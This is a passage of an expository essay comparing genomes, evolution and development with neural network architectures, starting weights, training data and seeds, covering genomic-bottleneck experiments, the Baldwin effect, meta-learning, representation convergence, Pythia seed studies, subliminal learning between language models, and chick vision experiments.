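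They then tested a newly generated p-network on digits it had never seen, with no further training. It got 94% right, compared with about 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. A g-network with 613 weights, a 1,038-fold compression, produced a p-network that got 79% right. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. The shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one, which suggests that part of the benefit came just from having weights of suitable sizes.

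The digit network learned Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, slightly more slowly than a random network did, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. If compression had kept only what is general about images, the digit network should have had a head start. The researchers suspected that both collections were too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

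The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of subjects such as cats and airplanes, and a nine-layer network with 1.4 million weights. With 92-fold compression, the generated network classified 76% of images correctly before any training, compared with 89% for a fully trained one. This time the skill carried over to a different task, reading house numbers in street photographs. A random network needed about 20 passes through the training images to learn this task. A network that started with the trained CIFAR-10 weights needed one pass, and one that started with the g-network's compressed version of those weights did just as well.

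When only the first layer was carried over, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers had specialized in telling cats from airplanes.

After ordinary training, a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah often moved in absurd ways, tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks from a g-network with only 4.9-fold compression made it run normally from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed networks adapted much more slowly because they had to unlearn movements that no longer worked.

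These results are good evidence that a short description can produce a specific skill. The evidence that a bottleneck speeds up learning is more mixed. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved along the same curve as random ones. The compression is also small compared with the human figure of 160,000. In principle the method could compress networks much more, since the length of a neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but the researchers did not test whether skills would survive greater compression.

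The method also has a biological problem. In each round, what the p-network has learned goes back into the g-network, but animals do not write what they learn into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and call the step Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) omits the copying back. Its network takes in a stream of ones and zeros and outputs whether the last few digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each time the stretch of digits gets longer, the network gains another copy of the same module, and a g-network generates the connections between modules. The error signal passes directly through the generated connections and adjusts the g-network's weights. As the task became harder, the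 number of weights to train stayed nearly constant, whereas with direct training it grew in proportion to the difficulty. Small networks built this way also withstood random damage better. In embryos, however, no error signal reaches the genes, so this method is no closer to how evolution works.

A genome might not need to specify the strengths of connections. In *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), a network with random, untrained connections reached about 83% on the clothing images after the researchers chose only which connections to keep. Listing those choices still takes one bit per connection.

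### The genome as a generative model

The g-network leaves out development, which Mitchell and Cheney (2024) try to include in *The Genomic Code*. They begin with two common metaphors for the genome, the blueprint and the computer program. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but genes do not correspond to parts of the body in this way. A blueprint also does not explain how to build anything, and the metaphor does not account for differences between genetically identical animals. A computer program does describe a process, but the term suggests explicit instructions that run in order, and nobody has found such instructions in DNA.

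Their own comparison is with an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. The first half, the encoder, compresses a picture of a horse into a few numbers, called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a picture. The middle is too narrow to hold the details of every horse, so training pushes the network to represent what horses have in common. The decoder can then turn new values of the latent variables into pictures of horses that were not in the training data.

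In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. The variables determine the properties of proteins and how tightly the molecules that switch genes on and off bind to particular stretches of DNA. No single variable corresponds to a leg or a fear, but together they restrict what cells are likely to do. Much of the rest of development follows from ordinary physics and chemistry, which the genome does not have to specify. In one type of autoencoder, each latent variable is a probability distribution, so the decoder must produce an acceptable output from slightly different numbers every time. Mitchell and Cheney see the same tolerance in embryos, which must cope with random molecular events like those that give a fly unequal numbers of bristles on its two sides.

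One large difference they point out is that an autoencoder's decoder is ready before it generates anything, whereas an embryo builds its decoder as it grows. Each new type of cell contains different proteins and makes different parts of the genome readable.

The account also shows why a model's training code is a poor match for a genome, even though both are small. A genome is a compressed description of a kind of animal. In a normal environment, a spider's genome reliably produces a spider that can spin a web. Training code, by contrast, is short because it leaves almost everything to the data, so the same few megabytes could produce a model that writes French or one that predicts the weather.

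The encoder half of the analogy is weaker. An encoder takes a particular horse and computes the numbers that represent it, but no biological process takes an adult animal, with everything it has learned, and computes the genes that would have produced it.

### How learning can steer evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a way for learning to influence genes without any such computation. If a useful behaviour takes effort to learn, animals whose genes already bring them close to it will learn it sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations, genes may come to supply what every individual once had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

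In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the idea with a very simple simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A type 1 gene puts the connection in, a type 0 gene leaves it out, and a type ? gene installs a switch that the organism can set for itself. All complete arrangements of the connections are equally worthless except one.

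The population has 1,000 organisms. On average a quarter of their genes start as 1, a quarter as 0 and half as ?. During its life an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and stops if it hits on the right arrangement. Its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, depends on *g*, the number of tries it needed:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1000)

An organism born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20, and one that never gets them all correct has a fitness of 1. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, including the ? genes, but not the switch settings their parents discovered.

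Without switches, only about one genotype in a million (2²⁰) would be right. The rest would all have a fitness of 1, so selection could not favor any of them over the others. With switches, genotypes that are close to right can also gain fitness, which lets selection improve them gradually. The useful arrangement has every connection in place, so a single 0 gene rules it out. About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0 gene (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). A typical one of these has 13 switches, so each try has one chance in 8,192 of succeeding, and the organism has roughly a 12% chance of success in its lifetime. A descendant with only five switches will usually succeed within a few dozen tries, for a fitness of about 19.4.

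In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution with learning found the right arrangement after far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never solved the problem, partly because of sexual reproduction. A perfect organism that mates with an ordinary one will probably have imperfect offspring, so without learning each perfect genotype left fewer than one perfect descendant on average and died out.

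The ? genes did not disappear, however. An organism with three switches needs about eight tries, which gives it a fitness of 19.85 instead of 20, so selection hardly favours removing them. Fontanari and Santos (2017) considered this a serious gap in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, because the simulation had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is unsurprising, and not that learned behaviour becomes innate. In one of their runs with the original settings, every organism had a ? gene at the same position by generation 91. The simulation has no mutation, so from then on no organism could be born with the whole arrangement.

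Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting, and followed each promising run until every organism was genetically identical. With learning, the fully innate arrangement took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, the event was too rare to observe, so they estimated its chance by extrapolation at about one in ten million. The Baldwin effect therefore occurs in this simulation, though five runs in six still ended with at least one connection left to learning.

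They also found that the innate arrangement was less likely to take over when learning was too easy. With 20 connections, it was most likely to take over when organisms had about 250 tries in a lifetime. With many more tries, organisms that still relied on switches did nearly as well as those that did not. Keesing and Stork had found much the same in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, where they evolved the starting weights of digit-reading networks. Too much training slowed evolution because networks could learn the task from any starting point. With too little training, there was no gradual improvement in fitness for selection to act on.

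It is uncertain how far this applies to real animals. Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains structures that are useless until the last piece is in place. Hinton and Nowlan themselves said that the effect matters only where evolution would struggle without learning.

### Selection for fast learning

The right arrangement in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never changes, so nothing beats having it from birth. If every generation faces a different problem, genes cannot supply the answer, and selection can only favour starting points from which an organism learns quickly. Machine learning has a procedure that looks for such starting points directly. *How to train your MAML* (2018) describes the method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning or MAML, as learning good initial weights, from which a few steps of standard training on a small dataset are enough. In its simplest form, MAML chooses the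 starting weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over tasks *T* of L*ₜ*( θ − α∇L*ₜ*(θ) )

L*ₜ* is the error on task *T*, and α is the learning rate. The expression in the outer brackets is one step of gradient descent. MAML measures the error after that step, on examples the network did not train on, so the starting weights may do badly on every task as long as one short step makes them do well.

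In a test with sine waves, the best starting point for a network depends on whether it can learn during its life. Each task is to fit one wave, with its own height and position, from ten points. A network that cannot learn can do no better than produce the average of all the waves. A network that can learn does better if it starts with a wave and adjusts it.

Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, ran this test with evolution in place of MAML's outer calculation. They trained each network for five gradient steps on each of 25 waves, selected for low remaining error, and passed on slightly mutated copies of the starting weights, not the trained ones. The evolved networks did about as well as MAML, and their output before any learning was already a sine wave. Evolution had supplied the shape that all the tasks shared, and learning then fitted the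 details of each one. MAML needed less data in simple cases like this one, but it has to calculate how the outcome of learning depends on the starting weights. Evolution doesn't need that calculation, which becomes impractical when learning takes many steps.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a claim that Buckman also makes, that natural selection itself follows a gradient. Imagine asexual organisms whose genotype is a number φ, bunched in a narrow bell curve around an average. Selection multiplies the number of organisms at each value of φ by their fitness, F. Across a narrow bunch, the logarithm of F is nearly a straight line with some slope *s*, so F is roughly proportional to *e* to the power *s*φ. Multiplying a bell curve of variance σ² by that factor gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted by σ²*s*. Therefore

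new average = old average + σ² × slope of log F

This is the update rule from microgpt, except that it raises log fitness instead of lowering a loss, and the population's variance is the learning rate. A population without variation cannot evolve, just as a network with a learning rate of zero cannot learn. Mutation widens the population's spread in every generation. To keep the spread narrow, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the population, which adds noise to each step.

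The second half of the derivation concerns what fitness measures. Grimmer's example is a species of bird in which every generation meets different predators and has to learn to recognize them. Each failure carries a small chance of death, ε. If *fₙ* is the chance of failing at the *n*th encounter, the logarithm of the chance of surviving childhood is

log F = sum over all encounters of log(1 − ε*fₙ*)

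Suppose ε is 1%. A slow learner that fails 60 times before it masters the task has a 55% chance of growing up. A fast learner that fails 20 times has an 82% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. So selection favours doing well throughout learning, not only at the end. The sum has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a later version of MAML that counts performance after every learning step. Evolution can increase the sum by improving either the starting weights or the learning rule, and Grimmer does not assume which will change more.

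The derivation treats genes as continuous, but real genes come in discrete variants. A follow-up, *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026), argues that the mathematics of quantitative genetics has always treated traits as continuous, which is fair for traits that many genes affect. The assumption of asexual reproduction seems a more serious limitation, because the way mating breaks up good combinations of genes was central to Hinton and Nowlan's problem. The derivation also includes no bottleneck, so a genotype can have as many numbers as the network has weights.

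Grimmer also estimates how much training data evolution had. A line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words, more than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. The comparison overstates the data available to evolution, because selection gets only one result per life and the line spans about 4,000 generations.

### Evolved networks that only look untrained

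Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026) used a similar set-up in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They evolved starting weights by training each network briefly, selecting the ones that performed best afterward, and passing on the weights those networks had before training. One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network balanced the pole for about five steps, no better than an untrained one. But its choices of left or right agreed with those of expert networks more often than expected by chance.

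The other task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. Here too, 4,000 generations of evolution did not improve performance before training. But the evolved network then mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for one that had not evolved. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, whereas the evolved networks separated all the categories at once.

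The journal eLife published two reviews alongside the paper, both critical. One reviewer found it implausible that evolution could pass on an entire set of weights, which is the genomic bottleneck objection. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that alternated short training with random noise, to show how much selection contributed. The reviewer also thought evolution should prepare a network for a range of tasks, rather than only one as it had here.

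The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery, very close to MAML and to the work of Fernando and colleagues. The reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. Each network had 100 passes of training per generation, and the evolved ones needed 148 to master the task, so slightly more training might have changed the overall results. The reviewer's tentative explanation was that evolution had pushed apart the network's internal representations of all the items, which turned a structured problem into an easy one.

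The single task seems to me the most damaging of these objections. </br>

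## What architecture and random starting weights contribute to a trained model

A language model starts with random weights, whereas the evolved networks in the last experiments started with weights that selection had tuned over thousands of generations. If the architecture and initial code are the language model's genome, they should affect how it turns out. Researchers can measure that effect directly by changing one part of the setup, keeping the rest the same and training again.

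### A chess program in a family home

Scott Viteri argued in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023) that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (transistors, gradient descent and the transformer, the architecture behind most language models). Viteri imagined an AI whose childhood resembles a human one in every relevant way, with a loving mother and peers it has to get along with. The essay argues that such an AI would not turn out deeply alien, although Viteri expected most people who work on AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) to predict that it would.

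Viteri's main reason for expecting the starting point not to matter greatly is that few kinds of mind work well. The most capable AI systems nearly all use the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal parts, such as detectors for curves. Viteri also makes a testable prediction that GPT-3 and a recurrent network (an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary) would behave much alike if they were trained to the same loss.

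Byrnes, who likens the training code to the genome, answered with a hypothetical version of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. A few added lines of code would make it wander around a house at random until it found a chessboard, then play itself day and night for ten years. Although it would have the same house and loving family as a child, it would learn only which chess positions are good. Viteri objected that such a program hardly counts as an AI, since it would fail in most environments. Byrnes thought this made the argument circular, because it restricts "AI" to systems that already resemble people.

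A system learns nothing from its environment until some code turns events into a loss or a reward. In another of Byrnes's examples, which was closer to what Viteri had in mind, a network watches family life on video and learns to predict the next frame. If its makers give it an internal hunger signal, it will learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video. The network may well say "I'm hungry", but in situations where other people would say so.

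Byrnes also pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created with a grammar that nobody had shown them. He doubted that a transformer with random weights would ever do the same if its training data contained no human language. Viteri suggested that people may start with something like pretraining, perhaps in the form of a reward function, which might be easier for a genome to specify. This concedes a good deal to the nature side, because a reward function in the genome is innate. In an addendum, Viteri agreed that the programmer has to put something in, but thought it would be enough to lightly shape the loop in which the AI interacts with its environment.

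How much the design matters depends on which designs are compared. Viteri was thinking of language models with different designs, while Byrnes compared language models with chess programs and children.

### Why the share has no fixed value

Suppose a laboratory trains two architectures, A and B, on each of two collections of text and gives all four models the same test. The table shows three possible sets of scores, all invented.

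| Invented case | A, text 1 | A, text 2 | B, text 1 | B, text 2 | Architecture's share | Data's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different texts | 50 | 70 | 54 | 74 | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Similar texts | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each design suits one text | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The shares divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

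total variance = architecture + data + interaction

In the first case the mean is 62. Architecture A averages 60 and B averages 64, each 2 points from the mean, so architecture contributes 2² = 4. The two texts average 52 and 72, each 10 points from the mean, so data contributes 10² = 100. Architecture's share of the total is 4/104, or about 4%.

In the second case, B still beats A by four points on either text. But the texts now differ by only two points, so data contributes 1 instead of 100, and architecture's share rises to 80%. Likewise, the heritability of a trait rises when everyone in a population has nearly the same environment, even though no gene has changed.

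In the third case, A and B have the same average, and so do the two texts. Neither factor has a share of its own, yet changing either one changes every score by 20 points. The *Achillea* plants were a milder case, since the tallest genotype at one elevation was the shortest at another. When factors interact like this, nobody can divide a result into a part from nature and a part from nurture. The four scores are a small norm of reaction. A designer can see from them, but not from the percentages, what to expect from each combination.

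A laboratory that trains each combination several times with different random seeds gets a fourth term, for chance.

### Two architectures and three collections of text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, filled in a real grid of this kind. One of their architectures was Llama, a transformer, which can refer back to any earlier token in its input. The other was Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses what it has read into a running state and so is closer to the recurrent network in Viteri's prediction. Each had about 420 million weights. After some 8 billion tokens of training, their average losses on five standard tests were as follows (lower is better):

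| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (a mixed collection) | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Data accounts for 98% of the variance in these six numbers, architecture for less than 1% and their interaction for about 1%, by the same calculation as in the invented cases. If the sample also included Byrnes's chess program, which would have a very high loss whatever text its makers supplied, architecture's share would rise to nearly 100%.

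The larger part of the study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a network saved at various points in training. The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the tests. Checkpoints of one kind of model fall along a single curve, and further training moves a model down the curve. Changing the training text produced a clearly different curve. Changing the architecture from Llama to Mamba barely shifted the curve, and changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once or most training settings had almost no effect. These results support Viteri's prediction, at least for loss.

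However, a plot of one loss against another compares models that have reached the same loss, and leaves out how much text and computing each design needed to get there. It also leaves out designs that never reach that loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues dropped the runs that used Adam, a common training method, because most of them failed to converge. Their grid also resembles a study of heritability in two prize-winning breeds, because Llama and Mamba had both already succeeded elsewhere.

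Averages can also hide cases where the effect of architecture depends on the training data. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's after training on FineWeb-Edu, but 0.11 higher after the Pile and 0.09 higher after C4. Some of this variation may be chance, because there was only one model for each combination of architecture and dataset. The researchers leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike.

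On less ordinary tasks, an architecture can prevent a network from learning the solution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. Transformers with a single layer did the shorter sums perfectly but never managed the longer ones, however wide the layer was. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which each output digit depends on whether a few particular input digits contain an odd number of ones. The network has to discover which input digits matter. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions differently from a transformer, was about ten times better at finding them.

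Architectures may differ in ways that ordinary text hides and an odd puzzle reveals, much as the fruit flies' genetic differences stayed hidden until something disturbed their development. The parallel is fair but limited, because the flies' genes supplied a working eye, while the designs of Llama and Mamba contain no English words.

### Whether different networks form the same representations

If Viteri is right that few kinds of mind work well, networks with different designs should come to resemble each other internally as well as in their scores. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network handles images and another handles text.

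A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. The third number in one network's list has nothing to do with the third number in another's, so researchers compare how each network's representations of different inputs relate to one another. For example, they might take 1,024 captioned photographs, feed the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. If the two networks were unrelated, about 1% of the neighbours would match by chance (10 out of 1,023). Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including the distances between them.

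Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in how researchers had used these measures. First, a network that uses more numbers for each item looks more similar to any other network by chance, at least on measures of the whole arrangement. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives networks with more layers more chances to score well. Larger networks usually use more numbers per item and have more layers, so they would seem to converge even if they did not.

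To correct for this, the three researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correction reduced the correlation between a popular measure of the whole arrangement and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are or on the whole arrangement.

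You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accepted the correction but disputed part of the conclusion. The neighbour test is local and ignores exact distances, while the other tests are global and depend on them, so the comparison had changed two things at once. They built a global test that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one tree, then counts the links that the two trees share. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened in both the local and the global test. These results suggest that models converge on which items go together across the whole collection.

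This is decent support for Viteri, although most of the agreement may come from the world rather than from a narrow range of possible minds. Two people who grow up in the same town will agree about which streets are near each other, whatever their genes. Such agreement is also weak evidence of how a network will use its map. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, and reports that models can agree in their representations and still disagree in their reasoning.

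### Ten runs of the same model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, held the architecture and the text fixed and changed the seed. They worked with Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and with five sizes of it, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size there are ten runs on the same 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the random starting weights and the order of the text.

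The runs mostly improved at similar points in training and finished with similar scores. The exceptions were two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, in which the loss suddenly spiked and performance fell.

Their answers to individual questions were another matter. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

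κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the answers are spread evenly among them, two runs would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree about 62% of the time. Their disagreements don't show up in benchmark scores, because both runs get about as many questions right. The flies' bristles have the same pattern of equal averages and individual differences.

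Sometimes the seed determines whether a model learns a skill at all. Baherwani and colleagues tested the Pythia runs on a simple repetition task, in which a sequence starts again and the model has to continue it as before. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned it, though at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

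In each run, the model acquired the skill suddenly. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. Just before a model could do the task, the relevant heads drew on all the earlier tokens about equally. Just after, some of them focused on the place where the sequence had appeared before. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, the earlier one did the task almost as well as the later one. Finding the right attention pattern seems to be the slow part of learning the task, and the seed affects how long that takes.

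Zhao and colleagues found the same split in their addition experiment, where they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in seed. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The researchers also took a larger model, the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, and made 80 copies, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into a group that failed and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached 25%. For a version three times as large, 10% was enough for every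 copy to reach it.

The seed's contribution has no fixed size either. If a fraction *p* of seeds produce a skill, the variance between runs is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed and zero when all or none do. Chance matters most for skills that a model has barely enough capacity or data to learn.

In the Pythia runs, however, "seed" covers two things with different biological counterparts. The order of the text is part of the model's experience, and only the random starting weights precede it. To separate the two, van der Wal and colleagues also released models that were supposed to differ from the original in their starting weights alone. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined these files and found that after the first step of training, the new starting weights had given way to the original model's. The text came in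 the original order too. Anyone who had used these models to isolate the effect of starting weights had been measuring something else. (The ten main runs do not have this fault, as far as Tang and colleagues checked them.)

The only difference the researchers could identify between these models and the original was that the optimizer, the part of the program that keeps a running average of recent gradients, contained something left over from the first step. By the end of training, the models' weights were as far from the original's as those of models that had read the text in a different order. This is the closest parallel in the literature on language models to the fly with six bristles on one side and eight on the other, because the starting weights and the experience were both the same.

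Engineers should be able to repeat the random events that shape a model, unlike those that shape a fly, and anyone can do this with Karpathy's microgpt. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia's 160-million-weight model using the original seed, but the results differed from the original more than they expected. They used eight processors instead of the original 32, which changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore the rounding errors. One of the reruns also used a newer version of the code with a different learning-rate schedule.

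### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that traces of a model's random starting weights survive training, even though those weights contain no information about the world. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it quite often answers cats.

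Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, found that it largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. They had a mathematical reason to expect this, which is easy to give in simplified form. Let *d* be the small change in weights that made the teacher love cats, and let the student start from the weights the teacher had before that change. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each weight affects each output. A gradient step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that step and *d* is

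*dᵀJᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

which is a square and cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, then, a small step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it some way towards it. If the student starts from other weights, the calculation guarantees nothing.

"Starting weights" in this argument means the weights of a finished base model, which already reflect pretraining. Tang and colleagues examined the random weights that models have before pretraining. They paired Pythia models that had the same random weights but were trained on the text in different orders, models that had different random weights but the same text order, and models that differed in both. To vary the random weights alone, they had to train replacements for the faulty files. They made similar comparisons with OLMo, another open model family, where the models could differ in the collection of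 text itself. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did and, for those students, the median rise in the animal's probability.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97%, up 35.3 points | 86%, up 9.6 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47%, up 6.0 points | 37%, up 2.1 points |
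| Data only (its order in Pythia, the collection in OLMo) | 16%, up 1.9 points | 48%, up 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, up 0.8 points | 37%, up 2.5 points |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, so the preference can pass between models without shared starting weights. It passed even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Shared starting weights still made a large difference in Pythia, where their influence lasted through an entire pretraining run on reshuffled text. In OLMo they made no visible difference, and sharing the text helped slightly more. I would not rely much on the exact Pythia figures for unlike pairs, because the strongest transfer in those pairs often came after so much fine-tuning that the student's general language ability had suffered.

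Some of the signal is in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect when teacher and student shared a base model, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. A teacher biased towards dogs apparently favours certain numbers, and a student can pick up the bias towards dogs from those frequencies alone.

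Larger models from different companies show the same mixture. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in a thousand before training. Other traits pass between model families more easily. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was told in its instructions that it was GPT. A student from Google's Gemma family trained on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, none of which contained the name "GPT". The student then ranked GPT first among possible identities for itself.

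Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student that had learned to favour wolves named them 50% of the time when the prompt opened with the same standard sentences as in training, and 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% before any training. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while fine-tuning all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary, but the dependence on the prompt is a good reason not to think of the trait as simply inherited.

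Two models with the same random starting weights are a little like identical twins, in that they began as copies and then had separate experiences. But the genome that twins share builds eyes and a fear of falling, whereas the starting weights that the models share are only noise. This noise probably determines which weights end up doing which job. If two models have divided up the work in roughly the same way, a change to the weights that makes one fond of cats will have a similar effect on the other.

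## Pretraining data compared with the experience of young animals and children

A language model's random starting weights contain nothing about the world, so all its knowledge has to come from training data. It is harder to say what a young animal has learned from experience, because its genes have shaped its development since long before birth. One way to find out is to control everything the animal sees from its first day and then train a neural network on the same images. If the network learns to do what the animal does, the images contained enough information to learn the ability, and there is less reason to assume that the animal was born with it.

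Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent to raise them. Chicks also imprint on, or become attached to, an object they see soon after hatching. They try to stay near it, so researchers can tell what a chick recognizes by watching where it goes.

### Chicks and networks that see the same object

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from one of Wood's earlier experiments. The chicks hatched in darkness, and an experimenter with night-vision goggles put each one alone in a white box with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object in the box was a virtual one on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed the same object, usually from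 a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Cameras recorded how long the chick spent near each. The test is hard because turning an object can change its image more than replacing it with a different object does. The chicks recognized their object from all 11 new angles, and Wood concluded at the time that newborn brains have this ability built in.

To give networks the same experience, the researchers built a copy of the box in a video game engine and recorded what a camera saw as it moved around inside. The networks had no labels to learn from. In the method closest to animal learning, which Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, applied to transformers, the teaching signal is time. Two views a fifth of a second apart probably show the same thing, so training makes the network's representations of successive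 frames more alike and pushes other frames away. The loss for each frame is

loss = −ln( *N* / *A* )

*N* is the sum of *e*^(*s*/0.5) over the next two frames, where *s* is the similarity between each frame's representation and the current frame's. *A* is the same sum over all the other images in the batch. The loss, −ln(*N*/*A*), has the same form as microgpt's −ln *p*, with *N*/*A* in place of the probability of the right symbol.

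After training, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. They then tested the classifier on an angle that was not in the classifier's training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

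(The smallest network learned from time, the other two from altered copies of single images.)

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related is built into its architecture. Extra layers add more of this structure, which helped a lot before training. But the 10-layer network learned so much more from the images that it scored higher than the 34-layer one after training. Built-in structure and learning can partly substitute for each other, so we can't tell from a newborn's good score which of them produced it.

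Transformers make no such assumption about neighbouring pixels, and they still matched or exceeded the chicks. The networks that learned from the order of images in time also tended to do badly at the same angles as the chicks. The laboratory withdrew Wood's original conclusion and now argues that the ability built into a newborn brain is a general one for learning from sequences of images.

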